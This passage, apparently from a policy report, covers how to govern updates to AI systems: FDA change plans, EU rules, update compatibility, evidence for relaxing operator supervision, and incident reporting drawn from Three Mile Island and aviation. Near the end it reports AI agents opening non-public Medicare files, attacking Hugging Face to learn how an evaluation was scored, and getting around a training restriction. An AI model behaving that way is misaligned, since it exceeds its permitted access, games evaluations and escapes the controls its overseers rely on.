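Fibresolve is an example of how a plan works in practice. The program helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the program uses the first version if those details are missing.

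In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of the system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Most of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without it whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% |

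The plan required the manufacturer to show that the second version was not worse by ten percentage points or more on either measure. The second version passed easily. For patients with the disease, it scored 3.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. The test supports the claim that the update did no serious harm, but it does not establish an improvement.

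A ten-point margin is wide for a program that finds 41% of cases. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the last, two updates could each lose nine points and leave the program finding 23%. The plan prevents this by also requiring every version to meet the original targets of correctly identifying more than 30% of patients with the disease and more than 80% of those without it.

The comparison used existing scans, so it provides no evidence about how doctors use the new version or whether patients do better. There are few data on how often manufacturers use plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for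 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) authorised in 2024. The two counts cover different sets of devices and are hard to reconcile, but in both, most devices had no plan. Some manufacturers may never intend to change their device, and others may find it difficult to say in advance what they will want to change.

### European rules and vehicle updates

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea. If a provider makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system, the system needs a new *conformity assessment*, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a provider can avoid a new assessment by defining future changes during the first one and recording them in the technical documentation.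 The Act does not specify how detailed the descriptions of these changes must be.

This uncertainty matters more in Europe than it would in the United States, where the FDA reads the plan. For hiring software and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A provider could therefore write "we will retrain the model to improve its accuracy", count every later version as planned, and hear no objection until a regulator investigates. A cautious provider would include the specific changes, pass marks and comparison with the original version that the FDA asks for.

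Medical devices also fall under separate EU law, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change plans to it. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the idea but argue that it solves only part of the problem, because a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. It does not suit a system that keeps learning from new data, or an agent that consults a database that other people update. Their objection is sound, although one of them works for Philips, which makes medical devices. It also applies to the payments agent, which uses a supplier file that changes every day.

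The best response is probably to treat these changes as conditions of use. The company can't plan each new entry in the supplier file, but it can set limits, such as a maximum share of payments that go to suppliers added in the past month, and review the agent if it exceeds them.

Road vehicles have their own system in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156. A carmaker must show the authorities that it has a sound process for managing software updates. Before each release, it must check whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, such as braking or steering, and if so get the approval extended. It must also tell the owner what the update is for. If an installation fails, the car has to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. That requirement would not help with an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse,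 so the carmaker still needs to test for that.

### Updates that surprise the operator

An update can make a system more accurate and still lead to more harm, because operators learn where the system goes wrong and check those cases most closely. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2019), people who worked with an AI adviser learned when to overrule it. If an update introduced errors in cases where they had learned to trust it, the person and the system together could do worse, even though the system alone had improved.

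Suppose the old agent makes ten errors in 1,000 payments, eight of them on handwritten invoices. The operator knows this and catches 90% of the errors on handwritten invoices, but only 20% of the others. The new agent makes six errors, and only one is on a handwritten invoice.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on handwritten invoices | 8 | 1 |
| Errors on printed invoices | 2 | 5 |
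| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Errors the operator catches | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Wrong payments sent | 2.4 | 4.1 |

The agent makes 40% fewer errors, but 70% more wrong payments go out. The staged release might not reveal this, because during those ten days the operator knows she is testing something new and checks everything carefully.

Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the old agent avoided all five of the new agent's errors on printed invoices, the new agent's compatibility is 985 out of 990, or 99.5%. The company should still read those five cases, because such a high score can be falsely reassuring. Developers can also train a new version with an extra penalty for errors that the old one did not make, though this usually makes the new version somewhat less accurate.

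The same calculation works for Fibresolve. The first version classified 222 of the 300 patients correctly and the second 228, and they gave different results for ten. The second version must therefore have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. It kept 220 of the first version's 222 correct results, a compatibility of 99.1%. A doctor who had learned how the first version behaved would probably notice little difference.

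Operators need to know which errors have become rarer, which are new, and when the change takes effect. At the payments company, the notice might read: "From Monday the agent reads handwriting much better. It now sometimes confuses the delivery date with the due date on printed invoices. Here are three examples." A notice that the new version is "more accurate overall" could do harm, because it encourages the operator to check less carefully without telling her which errors to look for.

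FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the changes they have made, summarise the device's current performance and explain how users will hear about updates. Of the devices Dabek and colleagues counted whose plans covered notification, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, 33% on a message on the screen and 30% on direct contact with users. Over half used more than one method. A radiologist mid-shift is unlikely to reread the instructions, so a message on the screen seems much more likely to reach her. OpenAI admitted a similar failure to inform users about a GPT-4o update, which it had not announced because it expected the change to be subtle. Its release notes also gave too little information.

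### How much evidence it takes to relax supervision

Reducing supervision is also a change, and the company needs evidence for it. This applies, for example, if the company wants to stop requiring human approval for a certain kind of payment because the agent never seems to get it wrong.

If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets *n* payments in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants to rule out any error rate that would make such a good run unlikely, so it looks for the p at which this chance is 5%. When p is small, that is

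p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 payments without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1%. This is called the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

But the company only knows that its operator found no errors, and she catches a share *d* of them. The limit therefore rises to 3 ÷ (d × n). To show that fewer than one payment in 10,000 is wrong when operators catch 70% of errors, the company needs

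n = 3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.0001) ≈ 43,000

checked payments without a single error found. At 1,000 a day, that takes 43 days and keeps more than six people busy. One operator who checks 160 a day would need 268 working days. Her detection rate is also uncertain. If it were 56%, the lower end of the range from the planted errors, she would need about 54,000 payments.

The company may not need such strong evidence. Under the expected-cost rule, a check stops being worth its cost *c* once p falls below c ÷ (d × h), where h is the harm from an error. Putting that value into the formula above gives

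n = 3 × h ÷ c

so the checks cost n × c = 3 × h. In other words, it costs about three times the harm of one error to show that checking for that error is no longer worthwhile.

| Harm from one error | Error rate at which checks stop paying | Payments to check, with no errors found | Cost at $2 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 in 70 | 300 | $600 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 1,750 | 7,500 | $15,000 |
| $28,600 | 1 in 10,000 | 43,000 | $86,000 |

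The formula no longer includes the detection rate. A less observant operator needs to check more payments to show a given error rate, but her checks are also worth less, so the company can stop them at a higher error rate. If she caught no errors, she would soon have checked 300 payments without finding one, and the company would correctly conclude that her checks were not worth $2, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent was safe.

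If the fine is $20 million, the evidence would cost $60 million, so the company should keep blocking payments to companies under sanctions, however well the agent has behaved.

The rule also applies only if the operator finds no errors. If the operator finds one, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the company needs to check 68,000 payments instead of 43,000. If the operator finds two, the 3 becomes 6.3. The company has to choose the number of payments in advance, because if it kept checking until the figures looked good, it would relax supervision too often.

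The payments also have to be reasonably independent. If half of the 43,000 are monthly bills from the same few suppliers, they provide little evidence about the rest. A 43-day run may miss the end of the financial year, when the most unusual invoices arrive.

When failures must be very rare, no realistic amount of operation can show that a system meets its target. Bosch and colleagues mention an architect of driver-assistance systems whose target is one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would need more than eight years. Engineers in such fields must also rely on other evidence, such as backup systems and analysis of how each part can fail.

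### What evidence survives an update

If the developer updates the model every month, the company will never complete a 43-day run on one version. Counting some of the evidence from earlier versions would help.

Some of the earlier evidence still applies to the new version. The bank's ability to recall a payment and the software's spending caps do not depend on the model, so earlier tests of them remain valid as long as nobody changed them. The saved invoices are still useful as tests, but the company has to run them again. The agent's confidence scores need to be recalibrated. The operator's detection rate holds only if the new version makes the same kinds of error, and the example of the handwritten invoices gives reason to doubt that.

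Evidence about the error rate can survive in part if the two versions behave almost identically. The new version can be wrong about a payment only if the old version was also wrong about it or the two versions differ. So

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of differences

Suppose the company has shown that the old version errs in fewer than one payment in 10,000. It then runs the new version in shadow for 30 days and finds no differences in 30,000 payments. By the rule of three, the versions differ in fewer than one payment in 10,000, so the new version errs in fewer than two. (Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be only 90% confident in the sum.)

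In practice, the old and new versions will differ in some of their actions. If there are 60 differences, a person can examine them all in three hours, whereas a new run of 43,000 checks would take more than 2,100 hours. Examining only the differences is by far the least laborious way to apply evidence about the old version to the new one, which is a good reason to keep updates small. It fails when a new model words, orders or times its actions differently throughout, because there are then too many differences to read.

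*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses a more general form of the problem, in which an AI judges one scientific study after another while its way of deciding keeps changing. The paper aims to limit how often the AI wrongly reports an effect over its lifetime. It suggests building test cases from real studies by shifting the true effect to just short of the point where the AI should report one. The payments company could similarly take real invoices, alter each one until it is barely wrong, and test every new version on them.

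### When to restore supervision

Restoring supervision should take far less evidence than relaxing it. A week of unnecessary checks costs the company some of its operator's time, while a week of missing checks may cost it a fraud. The company should write down what will bring the checks back:

- One serious error, such as a payment to a fraudster, in a category that no longer needs approval.
- Too many errors in the random sample.
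- An update to the model, instructions or tools that has not gone through the stages.
- A failure of the logs or the sample, since the company then has no way to notice the other problems.

The limit for the random sample can be calculated in a similar way. In a week of 300 checks at an error rate of 1%, the operator finds about two errors. If the limit is six, supervision will be restored by chance alone about once a year. If the error rate triples, she has about an 84% chance of reaching the limit within two weeks.

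The operator should be able to restore supervision immediately, without anyone else's approval. Relaxing it again should require approval from a second person, preferably one whose targets don't depend on how fast payments go out. Permission to run with less supervision can also expire, for example after three months, so that someone has to review the evidence again before renewing it.

A rule to return to approving every payment may be impossible to follow. Checking all 900 small payments takes 45 hours a day, and the operator has only three hours available. If the company has no other plan, she will start approving payments without checking them properly just when the agent has become less reliable. The company needs a plan its current staff can carry out, such as going back to the previous version, holding payments to new accounts, or limiting the agent to the number of payments she can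 check.

Once somebody has found and fixed the cause, the agent can resume work under closer supervision. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with a model for long-running tasks that it had been using internally, pausing the model and then restoring it with added monitoring. At the payments company, the fix is another update, so it goes through the same stages, and the count of error-free payments restarts from zero for whatever the fix changed.

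## How operating experience changes technical standards

If the payments company adds last year's fraud to its saved test invoices, its agent is less likely to miss the same kind of fraud again. Other companies with similar agents learn nothing. A technical standard could pass the lesson on to them, but only if someone reports the fraud, works out why it succeeded and persuades a standards committee to act.

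### From an event to a standard

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator, or whoever suffers the harm | The supplier doesn't miss its money for a month |
| Record | The operator and the software | The log contains the payment but not what the operator's screen displayed |
| Report | The company, to the developer or a regulator | The fraud falls outside the legal definition of an incident, or the company fears a lawsuit |
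| Investigate | The company, the developer or outside investigators | They stop at "operator error" |
| Compare | Someone who receives reports from many companies | Three companies describe the same fraud in different words |
| Recommend | Investigators or regulators | The advice is too vague to test, such as "improve training" |
| Adopt | A standards committee or a regulator | Members disagree about the cost |
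| Check | Auditors or regulators | Companies install the new screen, but it leaves out the fact that mattered |

Even if each of the eight steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 17% of events would get through them all. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because a standard doesn't need to respond to every event, and one well-investigated fraud may be enough to change it. But a strict reporting law still achieves little if nobody compares the reports.

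Investigators decide which lessons from an incident get passed on. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) describes a method from Australia's transport-safety investigators that starts with the event and works upwards. For the payments fraud, an investigator would first establish that money went to the wrong account, and then that the operator approved the payment because the account numbers matched. The investigator would next ask which safeguard should have stopped the payment, then examine the company's decision to let the agent edit the supplier's file, and finally the rules and audits that allowed it. An investigator who stops at the operator will recommend training her, but training would not have revealed the changed account number.

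### The accident at Three Mile Island

The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to changes at all these levels. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve stuck open when it should have closed, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

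The control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, but the panel light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. The vessel that held the reactor core had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, and assumed that the core was covered as long as that level was high enough. When the pressurizer seemed about to fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted. Little radioactivity escaped, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

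A similar event had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve had also stuck open and the operators had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The problem was noticed, recorded and investigated, and an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged his company to give operators clearer instructions. No such instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

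President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the operators' training met the NRC's standard and that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. The training still did not prepare the operators adequately for the accident, and the commission concluded that the standard allowed training to be shallow. Auditing the plant more strictly against that standard would therefore have found nothing wrong.

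The Kemeny Commission also recommended reviewing equipment by asking what information operators need to prevent and cope with accidents. Its examples included the full range of temperatures inside the reactor vessel and the actual positions of valves.

### From recommendations to requirements

NRC turned many of the findings into requirements for every American plant. Eisenhut, NRC's director of licensing, wrote in a later letter to plant owners, *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements*, that the staff had gathered the approved requirements into a single document by 30 October 1980. NRC's ten-year review describes what the owners had to do and what followed.

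| Subject | What changed | Result by 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Control rooms | Each plant listed its operators' tasks, compared the information they needed with what the control room provided, and proposed corrections | Work was well under way, and NRC knew of no serious design flaw left uncorrected |
| Training | Candidates had to pass a simulator examination and study heat transfer, fluid flow and severe accidents | An industry institute accredited each plant's operator training |
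| Sharing experience | A new NRC office analysed events from all plants, separately from the staff who licensed and inspected them | It had produced 35 case studies and 180 engineering evaluations |

The control-room reviews resemble how the payments company designed its operator's screen, which was to start from the decisions she makes. A plant that wanted to leave a significant flaw in place had to justify that in writing.

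The NRC also revised its event-reporting rule so that plants had to report more kinds of safety-related event, in more detail, but could stop reporting minor ones. Analysts recorded each report's sequence of failures in a searchable form, so that they could find the same sequence at another plant even if its staff had described it differently. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* says that companies formed their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within nine months of the accident. The institute later accredited the plants' training programmes.

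NRC needed to check how plants carried out its requirements. It had required a console that gathered a plant's most important safety readings in one place, but kept the requirement general so that each plant could choose its own design. NRC's *Control Room Design* reports that when staff examined the consoles at 57 reactor units, a large percentage did not meet the requirement. In response, NRC sent plants examples in 1989 of designs it had accepted and features it had rejected, with reasons, but did not add new requirements.

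Some changes took much longer. The final regulations on training nuclear workers were published on 26 April 1993, 14 years after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*. The article calls the process slow and cumbersome but says the result improved safety. Plants had started improving their training before the rule was issued, so the delay probably did less harm than its length suggests.

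The NRC credits the changes with making reactors significantly safer, but it is judging its own work. So much changed at once that nobody can separate the effect of better control rooms from that of better training. There is good documentation for the narrower claim that one accident changed what operators see at every American plant.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation had a failure similar to the one at Davis-Besse. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, says investigators then discovered that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots reported it to their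 company, which warned all its other pilots, but there was no way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in April 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). But the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and it recognised that this would discourage people from reporting. So it asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

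Reporting is voluntary, and NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter before they share a report. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can also avoid a penalty for it, under conditions set out in the FAA documents listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberate unsafe acts or accidents.

A compulsory system would have had trouble getting the United crew's report. A law that requires reports has to define what must be reported, usually by damage or injury, and the United flight landed safely. The crew discovered their mistake only after landing, and if they had kept quiet, probably nobody else would have known. Even when a near miss meets the definition, someone who fears punishment has reason to describe it as briefly as the law allows. The staff of a confidential system can also ask people why they acted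 as they did, which flight data alone does not show.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts over 2.3 million safety reports and 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activities during critical phases of flight. They also helped change the title of the pilot who is not at the controls from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring". Unlike the old title, the new one includes that pilot's job of supervising the flight.

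Confidential reports are better than compulsory ones for discovering problems that nobody had thought to define, but they can't replace compulsory reports, which are better for counting serious events. NASA warns that confidential reports are not a representative sample, because people choose what to report.

A similar system for AI would need an organisation that developers and operators trust and that cannot fine them. The payments operator could then report that she had nearly approved a fraudster's invoice, without telling her employer's regulator. EU aviation law supports a "just culture", which Johnsen and Park describe as protecting front-line staff from punishment for actions in line with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain for the largest AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots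 fly the same type of aircraft, but a report about an unusual incident with a new frontier model may identify the company even without naming it.

### Reporting rules for AI

AI developers face several separate reporting rules, and most of them start from harm that has already happened.

| Route | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; ten for a death; two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The main high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
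| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Duty in force since August 2025 |
| US crash reporting for automated vehicles | A crash that meets the severity threshold, if the automation was on within the previous 30 seconds | Five days for the most serious crashes; monthly for some lesser ones | NHTSA last made major changes in June 2025 |
| UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping | Critical incidents such as collisions, and safety gaps found in use | No fixed number of days | In force since 2021; a UN working party approved a broader draft for automated driving in January 2026 |
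| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Mainly death, injury or a realised catastrophic risk; also some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| OECD common reporting framework | None; organisations use it voluntarily | None | Published in February 2025 |

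The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. This could reveal a gradual decline that never produces a serious incident. Deployers must immediately report any serious incident they identify, first to the provider and then to the authorities. After a report, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect the search for causes.

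The UN rules for vehicles come closest to linking operating experience with approval. A manufacturer must monitor its system on the road, and the broader draft also covers performance in ordinary operation. The authority that approved the system receives the reports, so it can compare them with the manufacturer's original claims.

Elsewhere, reports go to different offices in different forms. The OECD has tried to standardise them with a list of 29 items that a report could contain, seven of them mandatory for anyone who follows the framework. Shared fields would help someone notice that a fraud in Sydney resembles one in Paris. Someone would still have to read both reports and take the result to a standards committee, but none of these reporting rules clearly assigns that job. California partly addresses this by requiring its emergency-services office to publish an anonymised annual summary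 of incidents from 2027.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company said its models had taken actions it did not intend.

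Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the breach in time. OpenAI had a record of the event by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and emailed the government on 10 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

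A 15-day deadline that started on 12 August would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by nearly four weeks. Neither would have shortened the time between June and August, because reporting deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. Better monitoring could have saved more time than a stricter deadline. The nine-day delay inside the government was a separate failure that a duty officer could probably have prevented. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up an operations centre, staffed around the clock, to receive such notices.

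The event probably would also not have triggered most of the rules in the table, even if it had happened in a country they cover. Nobody was killed or injured, and the agent disrupted no critical infrastructure. Yet an agent opening files without permission is a near miss that its developer, and everyone who uses that developer's agents, would want to know about. Information Age reports that Australia has set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

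### The Hugging Face breach

The second case produced much better evidence. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published outside investigations.

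METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 700 of 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored, and less at stealing the answers. That finding is useful to people who design such evaluations, and they could not have learned it from an entry in a list of breaches. But outside researchers depend on the company for access because they lack the legal power to demand records that the NTSB has after a crash.

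OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. In September, OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, matching a commitment by Anthropic. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

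No technical standard appears to have changed because of the breach. OpenAI can change its own rules in weeks, but they bind only OpenAI, and it can change them back. On 20 September, after the company's August changes, another of its agents got around a restriction during training, and OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. The August changes may still have prevented other incidents or helped OpenAI catch this one, but the new incident suggests that a standards committee should wait for some evidence that they work before copying them.

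### Why counts need exposure data

Suppose the payments company reports 12 frauds in a year and a smaller rival reports three. The first company made 250,000 payments and the rival made 25,000, so the first company had four times as many frauds but a lower rate, 4.8 per 100,000 payments compared with 12. The number of payments is the *exposure*, the amount of activity in which a fraud could have happened.

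Small counts also make these rates uncertain. With 95% confidence, the first company's rate is between about 2.5 and 8.4 per 100,000 and the rival's is between about 2.5 and 35, so a regulator could not yet tell which company is safer.

Even with exposure data, a count of reports is not a count of events:

reports = exposure × event rate × share noticed × share reported

If the payments company improves its operator's screen and she notices 40% of frauds instead of 20%, its reports will double even if the number of frauds stays the same. A regulator that punished the increase would discourage the improvement. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 3,000 reports a year at first, 32,000 by 1997, and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. This 40-fold increase does not mean that flying has become 40 times more dangerous, because more people fly and more of those who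 make mistakes trust the system enough to report them.

NHTSA's crash reports have the same weakness, because the agency does not adjust the counts for the miles each company's vehicles drive. The robotaxi companies that refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene withheld a similar figure. For AI agents, the right measure of exposure depends on the harm. For payment fraud, the number of changes agents make to suppliers' bank details would be a much better measure than hours of use, since an agent that spends all day reading invoices creates little risk. Incident rules should therefore require companies to report regularly how often their agents perform the risky action, even if they have had no incidents.

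### How fast standards should change

Standards change far more slowly than AI models. ISO, the international standards body, reviews its standards at least every five years. EEMUA first published its alarm guide five years after the Milford Haven explosion, and the guide's last two editions came out 11 years apart. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. A developer that released a new model every two months would release 30 in a five-year review cycle.

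Model updates are less of a problem for standards than they seem, because much of what a standard should contain doesn't depend on the model. Operators at Three Mile Island needed to see the actual position of a valve, and a payments operator needs to see where an account number came from. Updating a model doesn't change either need. But a standard that specified a test for a particular model's mistakes could be out of date before the committee published it.

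Revising requirements quickly can also create risks. In 1981, senior managers at NRC became concerned that the number of changes plants were making after the accident, and the way they were making them, could reduce safety. That October, NRC created a committee to review new requirements before the agency imposed them on plants. NRC also found that uniform requirements sometimes ignored important differences between plants, and that reviewing a plant individually could reveal a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety.

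Each revision to an AI standard could invalidate existing evidence, as a model update does. Small companies would struggle most with frequent revisions, since large ones could employ people solely to follow the changes. Committees may also overreact to a vivid incident by adding another approval request.

Reviewing costs and benefits before changing a standard is a reasonable safeguard, but the estimates may be little more than guesses. After the accident, NRC considered requiring older plants to install displays that showed when a safety system was out of service. It estimated the cost at $48.6 million for 71 plants. Its estimate of the benefit assumed that the displays would reduce operator error by about 2%, and NRC warned that the real figure could be very different. It closed the question without a new requirement. A trial at a few plants might have given it a better estimate. Similarly,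 planting errors in an AI system's output could help measure whether a new screen helps operators catch them.

There is also a good argument for eventually putting lessons into binding rules, because a warning is easier to forget once the people who remember the accident have left. Johnsen and Park cite research by Britain's workplace-safety regulator which found that rules requiring attention to human factors made companies permanently more willing to consider them.

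The best compromise is to let different kinds of guidance change at different speeds. NASA's alerts can reach people within days because they don't have to become rules first. Test cases and examples can change every few months, as staged updates reveal new kinds of error. The requirements can then stay the same for years, as long as someone checks whether companies meet them. The NRC's experience with the safety consoles supports this division, because the general requirement was hard to apply until plants had examples of what passed and what failed.

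For the payments fraud, companies would receive an alert this week telling them to hold any payment if an agent has just changed the recipient's account details because of an email. A new test case containing the fraudster's email and invoice would follow next month. The standard would require that operators can see the source and date of any change to the information they rely on, whatever model the agent runs on.
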